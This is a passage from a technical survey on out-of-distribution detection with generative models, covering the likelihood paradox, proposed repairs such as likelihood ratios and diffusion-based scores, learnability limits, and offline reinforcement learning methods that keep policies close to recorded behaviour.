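The needle stands for data with a lower intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an input can vary. Kim, Phee and Yoon cite estimates of 26 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for house numbers by one method, and 11 and 7 by another. This difference also explains why a model trained on photographs can give high density to house numbers, but not the reverse. Photographs vary more, so they occupy a larger region. If a model trained on house numbers gave that region high density, the region would have substantial probability and the model would generate photographs.

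Low dimension makes the paradox possible, but it does not explain why a model would place a narrow peak of density on unfamiliar images. Kamkari and colleagues attribute that placement to local correlations, and call the two explanations complementary.

### Typical inputs are not the most likely ones

In high dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain almost none of the probability, even for the simplest distributions. One example is a distribution over 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many as a small colour image has. The squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 3,072, so samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ from the centre, and about 95 percent lie between 54.0 and 56.8. The density is highest at the centre, and a typical sample's log-density is lower by about $3072/2=1{,}536$ nats. But there is so little volume near the centre that samples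 practically never fall there.

The region that holds nearly all the samples is called the typical set. In 2019, Nalisnick and several co-authors proposed a test based on it. This typicality test flags inputs whose log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction, not only those with low likelihood. It would reject the centre of the Gaussian, and it could reject images of house numbers because their likelihood is too high.

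Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Consider strings of 100 binary digits, each with a 75 percent chance of being 1. A typical string has about 75 ones, so the string of 100 ones is not typical, even though it is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular string with 75 ones. Replacing one of those strings in the typical set with the string of 100 ones gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set therefore can't be preferred to this new set for being small and probable. It differs in that its members are all nearly equally likely, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that should matter for detection.

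Li and colleagues also note that which point looks unusual under the Gaussian depends on the feature chosen for the comparison. A point at the centre is atypical if we judge by distance, but its coordinates average exactly 0, as expected of a sample. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at the expected distance of 55 from the centre, but its average of 1 is 55 standard deviations too high.

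### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even an exact density cannot guarantee detection, because densities depend on how inputs are recorded. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. A second camera that stores $z=x^2$ records the same information, but squaring moves dark values closer together and bright ones further apart, so the density of $z$ is $1/(2x)$. A pixel with a brightness of 0.1 then has a density of 5, and one with a brightness of 0.9 has a density of 0.56.

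The same trick can produce almost any ranking. Let $p_0$ be positive everywhere, and let $s(x)$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Leave the first $D-1$ coordinates alone and replace the last one by

$$f(x)_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p_0(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The change-of-variables formula divides the old density $p_0(x)$ by $p_0(x)/s(x)$, so the new density is $s(x)$. One could choose $s$ to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Choosing $s(x)=1$ makes the density the same everywhere, so a typicality test also accepts every input.

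Requiring the data to follow a standard normal distribution in the new coordinates does not solve the problem. For data with two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of any two chosen inputs and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A flow could therefore map the training data exactly to a standard normal distribution and still map an anomaly to the point of highest density.

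In one example, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are close to black. A person would call the white pixels anomalies, but they have the same density as the black ones because their values fall within a very narrow range. Density and typicality tests that use the exact density would both instead flag a particular shade of dark grey.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that developers rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector. But sensors, tone adjustments and resizing all affect pixel values, and nobody tunes these steps for novelty detection. The theorem implies that density alone cannot guarantee detection of unfamiliar inputs, but not that the usual pixel coordinates cause those inputs to receive high likelihood.

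### Detection depends on a second density

When developers know $q$, the best score is the ratio $q(x)/p_0(x)$. It avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Li and colleagues conclude that $p_0(x)$ alone does not measure whether an input came from another distribution.

In their simplest example, training data follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD data follow $N(2,1)$. Under the true density, an input is more novel the further it is from 0. Let $X$ be a random training input and $Y$ a random OOD input. The OOD input gets the higher novelty score when $Y^2>X^2$, or $(Y-X)(Y+X)>0$. The two factors are independent, and each is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so

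$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\big(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big)^2\approx0.855$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Now replace the true density by $N(\mu,1)$ and move $\mu$ far to the left. The model fits the training data ever more badly, but its ranking approaches "larger means more novel", which is the ranking by $q(x)/p_0(x)=e^{2x-2}$. The AUROC then approaches $\Phi(\sqrt2)\approx0.921$, the highest that any score can reach here. At $\mu=-2$ it is already 0.921 to three decimal places.

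The wrong model does better only because its error happens to suit this shift. If the OOD data followed $N(-2,1)$ instead, the true density would still score 0.855, while the wrong model, centered far to the left, would score 0.079. Without knowing the direction of the shift, a developer would have no reason to prefer the wrong model.

The level of detail a model captures also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures breeds accurately will then rate a typical dog as 100 times more novel than a typical cat, which is useless for detecting other species.

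They also looked for a conflict between fit and detection in trained models:

- They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features that a classifier extracts from ImageNet photographs. Replacing the estimated covariance step by step with the identity matrix made the model fit familiar images worse, but it steadily improved detection of images from new classes.
- They trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected poorly. As likelihoods improved, detection got better at first and eventually got worse again.
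- They scored images by the denoising error of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a set of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that partly trained flows detected unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better, especially when the images differed in content. These findings show that a better likelihood does not necessarily mean better detection. None of the trained models had the exact density, so the experiments cannot show how an exact density would perform on real images.

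### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the models. They find it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have disjoint supports, since even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would not include a house number. If so, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every house number, and Bishop's rule would work perfectly if it used that density. A change of coordinates would make no difference, because zero density stays zero. On this view, any positive density that a model assigns to a house number is an estimation error.

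Such an error can be very small. Suppose the training distribution is uniform over a million familiar images, and there are 100 unfamiliar ones. A model that spreads 0.01 percent of the probability evenly over the unfamiliar images gives each of them a slightly higher probability than any familiar image. Its average log-likelihood on familiar images falls by only 0.0001 nats, and one in 10,000 of its samples would be unfamiliar.

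The same reasoning applies to the 2018 experiments, where a typical house number had about $10^{994}$ times the density of a typical photograph. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 47 percent as wide as another in every direction has a volume about $10^{1007}$ times smaller. Even with $10^{994}$ times the density, the smaller region would hold only about one ten-trillionth as much probability. The error would not show up in the model's samples or its test score. Training would do little to remove it, because maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for assigning low probability to the training data and barely at all for placing a little probability elsewhere.

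Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the supports do overlap, no method could separate the two datasets perfectly, and a wrong model could detect outliers better than the right one. To demonstrate the second point, they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected celebrity faces better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). Li and colleagues take results of this kind as evidence that density is the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues instead reject the assumption of overlap, because they find these consequences implausible for house numbers and photographs.

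They concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset would make the supports overlap. Le Lan and Dinh are right, but overlap alone is not enough to produce the paradox. If every house number differs from the nearest noise-free photograph by a root mean square of 0.1 per pixel value, and the noise added to the photographs has a standard deviation of 0.01, then house numbers have a positive density, but their log density is about 150,000 nats lower than that of the photographs. The exact density in pixel coordinates could favour house numbers only if they lay among the photographs.

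A distribution's exact density can be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on the distribution's own samples. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned lower likelihoods to the clothing images it generated than to handwritten digits. The flow's density is by definition the exact density of the images it generates, so in this case even an exact density fails to flag the digits as unfamiliar. Whether the true distribution of clothing photographs has the same property is unknown.

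### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible. Low variance, low complexity, low entropy and low intrinsic dimension are different measures of how simple the unfamiliar data are, and they often occur together. The work on local correlations explains why a model trained on one kind of image also assigns high density to another. The argument about volume explains why the model can do so without generating images of the second kind, and Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to show how a nearly perfect model could fail. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. If the supports were disjoint and the model perfect, the KL term would be infinite and house numbers would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, but the observed values are finite.

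The dispute is over the true density of the training images. If house numbers have high density under it but lie outside its typical set, even a perfect model would give them high likelihood. A perfect model would not do so if they lie outside its support. Results from trained models do not settle which is true, although the PixelCNN++ experiment shows that at least part of the problem comes from how models extrapolate.

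Both sides agree that developers must say what they want to detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that essentially any score computed from a single input, even one that uses the exact density, does no better than guessing on some unfamiliar distribution. For example, moving every sample from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution $p_0$ to the diagonal line through the centre, without changing its distance from the centre, produces a very different distribution. The samples' densities under $p_0$ still have the same distribution as before, so density and typicality tests both have an AUROC of 0.5.

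### Beyond images

Kim, Phee and Yoon looked for the paradox of unfamiliar inputs receiving high likelihood in 47 tabular datasets, where each input is a row of measurements. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods compared. Its only score below 0.5 was 0.465 on a dataset about yeast, where 8 of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5. The researchers chose each method's settings by its average score on these same datasets, which would require labelled anomalies in practice, but all the methods had this advantage.

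They attribute the difference between tables and images to two properties of tables. First, most of the tables had fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The gap of 307 nats in the Gaussian example above is 0.1 nats per dimension. With 10 dimensions, the gap would be only 1 nat, and random variation would often hide it. To test the effect of the number of dimensions, they converted images into statistically independent components, kept between 30 and 1,024 of them, and trained flows on those.

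| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | house numbers | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

Reducing the dimension weakened the paradox but did not remove it, since the AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all three problematic pairs. Columns in a table are also usually less closely related than neighbouring pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension was at most 2 percent of the number of values for four image datasets, and between 39 and 81 percent of the number of columns for four tabular datasets.

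The anomalies in these tables may also seldom be simpler than the normal rows, so the benchmark would rarely create the conditions for the paradox. Kamkari and colleagues note that the paradox is not exclusive to images, and Kim, Phee and Yoon treat genomic data, which has many, often strongly related columns, as an exception to their account of typical tables.

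## Attempts to repair novelty scores

The best novelty score is the ratio $q(x)/p_0(x)$, but developers rarely know the density $q$ of unfamiliar inputs. Most repairs therefore compare the likelihood with a second quantity, and choosing that quantity amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Dividing by a second density

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren and colleagues replace $q$ with a background model. They corrupt copies of the training inputs at random, which destroys the objects but keeps general statistics such as the share of black pixels, and train a second model $p_{\text{bg}}$ on the copies. The novelty score is

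$$\log p_{\text{bg}}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)$$

In the earlier example, a plain background saved 900 bits, which hid a strange object that took 868 bits more than usual. If the background model also saves 900 bits, the savings cancel and only the object affects the score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that this works only if the probability of an image splits into a background factor and an object factor, and both models fit the background equally well. Ren and colleagues report large improvements on images and genomic sequences.

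Serrà and colleagues use a general image compressor such as PNG instead of a trained background model, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). If the compressor shrinks an image to $L(x)$ bits, the score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x)$$

This is also a likelihood ratio, with $2^{-L(x)}$ in place of $q(x)$. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The scores are −1.0 and −0.5, so the house number now correctly looks more novel. The correction assumes that the model's advantage over the compressor is largest on familiar images. It needs no extra training, whereas Ren and colleagues' method has two settings to tune.

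### Batches, ensembles and extra statistics

Nalisnick and several co-authors designed their 2019 typicality test for batches. It flags a batch of $M$ inputs if

$$\Big|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\Big|>\epsilon$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. If familiar log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 40 nats and unfamiliar ones average 20 nats higher, a single image reveals little. The average of 25 images has a standard error of 8 nats, so a batch of unfamiliar images stands out by 2.5 standard errors. One unfamiliar image among 24 familiar ones moves the average by only 0.8 nats. The test therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs arrive together, which suits a faulty camera better than a patient with a rare disease.

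Choi and colleagues' WAIC, named after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, uses several independently trained models. It penalises disagreement between them:

$$\text{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

One score subtracts the variance of several models' log-likelihoods from their mean, and low values indicate novelty. On average, the models give house numbers a log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than photographs. Subtracting the variance removes this gap if the models agree closely on photographs and their log-likelihoods for house numbers have a standard deviation of 48 nats, because $48^2\approx2{,}300$. The score assumes that models disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, but models with the same architecture may make the same mistake.

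Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, applies to variational autoencoders. It keeps the decoder fixed, searches for the distribution of codes that best explains one particular input, and measures how much this improves the lower bound $\mathcal{L}$ on the log-likelihood:

$$\text{LR}(x)=\max_{q_z}\mathcal{L}(x;q_z)-\mathcal{L}\big(x;q_\phi(z\mid x)\big)$$

Both terms contain the same $\log p_\theta(x)$, which cancels, leaving only the encoder's error. A high density therefore cannot make an unfamiliar image seem familiar. The method assumes that the encoder handles familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, and measuring its error requires a separate optimisation for every input.

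*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* calculates several statistics $T_i(x)$ from a trained model, such as the likelihood and the parts that make it up. It then estimates how often each value occurs in the training data:

$$S(x)=-\sum_i\log\hat p_i\big(T_i(x)\big)$$

This extends the typicality idea to single inputs, but an unfamiliar input escapes if all its statistics are ordinary.

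Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) combine extra statistics with a batch test in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method uses probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution over many variables by repeatedly mixing and multiplying simpler ones. Every node of the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables. The method calculates the likelihoods at $m$ chosen nodes, averages the resulting vector over a batch of $T$ inputs, and measures its distance from the average that the circuit predicts.

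Suppose two independent symptoms occur in 80 and 60 percent of training patients. If the rates become 65 and 100 percent, the average likelihood of a whole record stays at 0.35. The averages at the two symptoms' own nodes change from 0.68 to 0.59 and from 0.52 to 0.60, which reveals the shift and shows which variables are involved. The test raises an alarm when the distance exceeds

$$\tau\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{T}+\frac{z}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}$$

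where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the node likelihoods and $z$ sets the false alarm rate. Bhumika K and colleagues calculate the expected average and $\Sigma$ exactly from the circuit, without any held-out data. The drawback is that the test compares the batch with the circuit, not with the real training distribution. Since the threshold shrinks as the batch grows, even a slightly inaccurate circuit will eventually reject batches of perfectly ordinary inputs. The method also handles only discrete variables so far.

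### Repairs that break working cases

Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on ResFlow, a normalizing flow. The table gives AUROC for some of their dataset pairs, with the training dataset named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CelebA, house numbers | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
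| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.949 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.933 | 0.685 | 0.992 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every correction helped with house numbers. But plain likelihood already separated handwritten digits from clothing almost perfectly, and on that task the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both lowered the AUROC to well below 0.5. The complexity correction subtracts more from the novelty scores of clothing because pictures of clothing are more complex than pictures of digits. This correction works when unfamiliar images are simpler than the training data, but it can make detection worse when they are more complex.

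SPEM is Kim and Yoon's own method and builds on their finding that a little noise makes house numbers unlikely. It adds more noise to inputs that look less familiar:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\big(0,\,((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $\lambda$ is the input's greatest similarity to any training image, according to a network pretrained on ImageNet. The flow then scores $x'$. The results are excellent, but $\lambda$ alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. A variant that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, did about as well as SPEM. The pretrained network evidently accounts for most of SPEM's performance, and the flow mainly measures how much noise it was given.

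Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone on these pairs. To test what the flow can add, they drew artificial similarities that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.76. With a flow trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, SPEM raised the AUROC to 0.82. But the flow's ordinary likelihood reaches 0.997 on that pair, so a developer would have done better using that likelihood on the unaltered images.

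### Noising and denoising an image

A diffusion model can score novelty without using likelihood, by the squared error it makes in restoring an image from a noisy copy, $x_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\varepsilon$. Graham and colleagues' DDPM-OOD (2023) measures this error at a range of noise levels. The premise is that a model trained only on familiar images will restore unfamiliar ones badly.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show when this assumption fails, even for a perfect denoiser. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error outputs the mean of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. Let $D_{p_0}$ be that denoiser for the training distribution and $D_q$ the one for the unfamiliar distribution. The difference between the average errors on unfamiliar and familiar images is

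$$\Delta=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_q(x_t)\|^2-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\|x-D_{p_0}(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(x_t)-D_{p_0}(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The error on an unfamiliar image, $x-D_{p_0}$, is the sum of $x-D_q$ and $D_q-D_{p_0}$. Given $x_t$, the first part averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes from the expected squared error. This leaves the expected square of each part. The first is the difficulty of denoising the image, and the second is the mismatch between the two denoisers, which is never negative. But if unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise than familiar ones, the difference in difficulty can outweigh the mismatch, just as low entropy can outweigh poor fit in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity for likelihoods.

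For example, suppose familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$, unfamiliar ones follow $N(0,0.25)$, and the added noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for familiar inputs halves its input and has a mean squared error of 0.5. The ideal denoiser for unfamiliar inputs would have an error of 0.2. Using the familiar denoiser on them instead adds a mismatch of 0.11, for a total of 0.31, which is still lower than the error on familiar inputs. Javid and colleagues estimated both terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The mismatch offset only 18 to 51 percent of the gap between the ideal errors.

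### Two sheets and a sensitivity score

Unfamiliar inputs can have lower errors even when they vary as much as familiar inputs do within each group. In Javid and colleagues' example, familiar inputs lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar inputs on the plane halfway between them. Only the direction across the sheets matters, so let the sheets be at −1 and 1 and the unfamiliar inputs at 0. For an input $x_t=x+\sigma\varepsilon$, the best estimate of the original position is $\tanh(x_t/\sigma^2)$.

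With a lot of noise, the denoiser cannot determine which sheet an input came from, so it outputs a position near the middle. This produces larger errors for the familiar inputs than for the unfamiliar ones. With little noise, it moves every input to the nearer sheet, and the unfamiliar inputs again have the larger errors.

The denoiser's uncertainty about the original position (the variance of the positions that could have produced $x_t$) does not have this problem. It is highest near the middle, where $x_t$ could plausibly have come from either sheet.

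| | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Uncertainty, familiar | Uncertainty, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High noise ($\sigma=2$) | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Low noise ($\sigma=0.5$) | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Javid and colleagues prove that the average uncertainty is higher for the unfamiliar inputs at every noise level in this model, though the gap vanishes as noise drowns out the input. It is possible to measure this uncertainty by nudging the noisy input and seeing how far the output moves, because for an ideal denoiser

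$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D_{p_0}(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions $v_j$ and records how the activations $\phi$ in one of the network's intermediate layers respond:

$$r_j=\frac{\phi(x_t+\delta v_j)-\phi(x_t-\delta v_j)}{2\delta},\qquad C=\frac1{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32}r_jr_j^{\top}$$

The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $C$, averaged over a few noise levels. DUO rescales this score and the reconstruction error so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar images, then takes a weighted average of the two.

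Sensitivity alone would not be enough to detect every unfamiliar input. In the two-sheet example, an unfamiliar input at position 3 clearly lies nearest the sheet at 1, so at low noise there is almost no uncertainty about where it came from. It can still be detected by its reconstruction error, which is about 4.

The proof concerns the output of an ideal denoiser, not the intermediate layers that DUO uses. Javid and colleagues choose the layer that best distinguishes familiar images from rotated and upside-down copies of them. They use no real unfamiliar data to choose it, but they assume that a layer that reacts to rotation will also react to other kinds of novelty.

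### What an average of 0.897 conceals

Javid and colleagues tested DUO on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house numbers and CelebA's celebrity faces. They used each dataset in turn for training and the other three as unfamiliar data. The table gives the average AUROC over all 12 pairs and the results for three of those pairs.

| Detector | Average | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, faces | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
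|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Density of states | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.520 | 0.491 |
| WAIC | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.530 | 0.502 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.538 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.887 | 0.475 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.462 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.642 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.657 |

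EigenScore estimates uncertainty at the denoiser's output, and DiffPath uses the path an image takes as the model turns it into noise. DUO has the highest average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.5 seconds for EigenScore. Adding the complexity correction to the diffusion likelihood lowered the likelihood's average slightly, to 0.576.

DUO's average is far above its two worst results because it scores above 0.98 on seven of the 12 pairs. If the novelty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.897 catches 56 percent of unfamiliar images while falsely flagging 5 percent of familiar ones. At 0.657 it catches 14 percent, and at 0.544 only 7 percent, compared with 5 percent for random flagging. If the detectors were ranked by their worst pair, DUO would come second to a method called LMD, which averages only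 0.771 but never scores below 0.569.

A developer also cannot pick the best detector for each pair of datasets without knowing in advance what inputs will turn up. DiffPath does well at telling faces from CIFAR-100 images, but scores 0.328 on faces when the training data are house numbers.

Most of these pairs also swap one whole dataset for another that differs in framing, colour and subject. A skin clinic is more likely to see an unfamiliar disease photographed with its usual camera. The closest test here is telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which both contain small photographs of everyday things but in different categories. DUO scores 0.876 on this pair in one direction and 0.657 in the other, but averages 0.999 on high-resolution faces, where the unfamiliar images are animals and microscope pictures. These benchmarks also don't measure whether a method flags the images a classifier would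 get wrong.

### Molecular complexes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) compared novelty with prediction errors. They trained a diffusion model on 10,510 protein–ligand complexes, in which a small molecule such as a drug is bound to a protein, and held out seven families of proteins. They also trained GEMS, a separate model that predicts how strongly the molecule binds. Across eight test sets, the median log-likelihood under the diffusion model had a correlation of −0.88 with GEMS's average error, so GEMS tended to be less accurate on test sets with less likely complexes.

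That figure leaves out the carbonic anhydrases, a held-out family whose ligands have few atoms. The diffusion model assigned them higher likelihoods than it assigned its own training data, as the flows did with house numbers. Graber and colleagues also prove that likelihood bounds the prediction error with high probability, but only for complexes drawn from the training distribution, so the guarantee does not cover new protein families.

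To detect the carbonic anhydrases, they added 18 measurements of the path a complex takes as the model turns it into noise, such as how winding the path is and how abruptly its speed changes. Combining these with the likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.951 for that family, 0.963 for HIV proteases and 0.639 for transporter proteins.

Graber and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but their detector fits one density to familiar complexes and another to examples of the shift it is meant to detect. It therefore estimates $q$ from samples of $q$, which developers would not have for a truly new protein family. The results show that the paths contain useful information. But simpler detectors, fitted only to GEMS's features of familiar complexes, reached 0.919 on the transporter proteins, though the researchers picked the best of five such detectors for each family.

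### When novelty detection is learnable

Training without unfamiliar examples also limits what any method can guarantee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study a learner that sees only familiar inputs. They consider a collection of distribution pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution, and ask whether one learner can approach the best possible detector for every pair as its training sample grows.

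A learner cannot always match the best detector if the collection contains every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all deployment inputs are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs might all lie below 0.2, or all above 0.8. In either case, the best detector flags only the range where they lie and has an error rate of 10 percent. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine which range to flag, and flagging both doubles the error rate.

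An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUROC. It also shows that detectors based on fully connected neural networks can learn every pair whose supports do not overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, and the guarantee may require training on most of the familiar ones, so it has no practical use. The paper concludes that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

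*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. Even when the familiar and novel distributions have supports that never overlap, an input the learner has not seen may come from either one. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, no learner can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every such pair of distributions. When $\alpha$ is 1 percent, this limit is 0.99 percent, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 1 percent. The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable whenever the detector class has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector for every pair.

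Their positive results add assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the learner can accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, so its only errors are false alarms. The learner can measure how often those occur on fresh familiar examples and keep collecting data until they are rare enough. No fixed sample size works for all distributions unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, and even then the required sample can be huge. A grid with ten steps per dimension has 100 cells in two dimensions and $10^{3072}$ for a small colour image.

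Garov and Chaudhuri also give a guarantee for a rule close to Bishop's. It requires that the supports do not overlap and that the training density changes no faster than a known limit. The density must then fall smoothly to zero before reaching any unfamiliar input, so a learner that estimates it well enough can stay safe by accepting only inputs where it is high. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the density estimate is at fault when the supports are disjoint. However, the sample needed to estimate a density from smoothness alone also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

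## Keeping a policy close to a model of past behaviour

A novelty detector flags inputs after they arrive. An agent's actions partly determine its future inputs, so developers can also use a generative model of past behaviour to steer the agent away from unfamiliar actions before it takes them.

### Choosing among familiar actions

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same recorded experience of a simulated hopping robot. Only one agent controlled the robot while learning, and the other did much worse in every trial. Another agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon overestimated the value of actions the expert had not taken, and so preferred them.

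Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a variational autoencoder to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. In each new state, it works as follows:

1. The autoencoder proposes $n$ actions.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value $Q(s,a)$.

In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave doses of 1 to 4 units, and a value model wrongly scored 10 units highest. If the autoencoder proposes only doses in the doctors' range and $\Phi=0.5$, the agent cannot give more than 4.5 units. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, BCQ imitates the doctors. As $n$ and $\Phi$ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

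Taking the best of many proposals also magnifies the autoencoder's errors. If 1 percent of its proposals are for 10 units, the agent gives that dose in about 10 percent of cases with $n=10$ and in 63 percent with $n=100$.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler version that allows only recorded actions. The guarantee covers finite problems in which an action always has the same result in a given state, since a good recorded result could otherwise have been luck. It also requires that the records not break off in the middle of a run. Under these conditions, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps, and this policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded state.

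In the original experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data on every task, even when 30 percent of that policy's actions were random. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, existing methods of this kind failed to outperform it.

### Avoiding unfamiliar states later on

A familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar state. Suppose an agent may take only steps with a density of at least 0.05 in its training data. Turning left has a density of 0.2 but leads to a passage where no action has a density above 0.001. Turning right has a density of 0.1, and the agent can keep taking actions with that density afterwards. A check on the current step allows both turns. Planning several steps ahead helps only if the passage falls within the planning horizon.

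Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the density with a function $G(s,a)$ that takes the future into account. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $f(s,a)$, and $P$ is the density of the training data, $G$ must satisfy two conditions:

$$G(s,a)\ge-\log P(s,a),\qquad \min_{a'}G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\le G(s,a)$$

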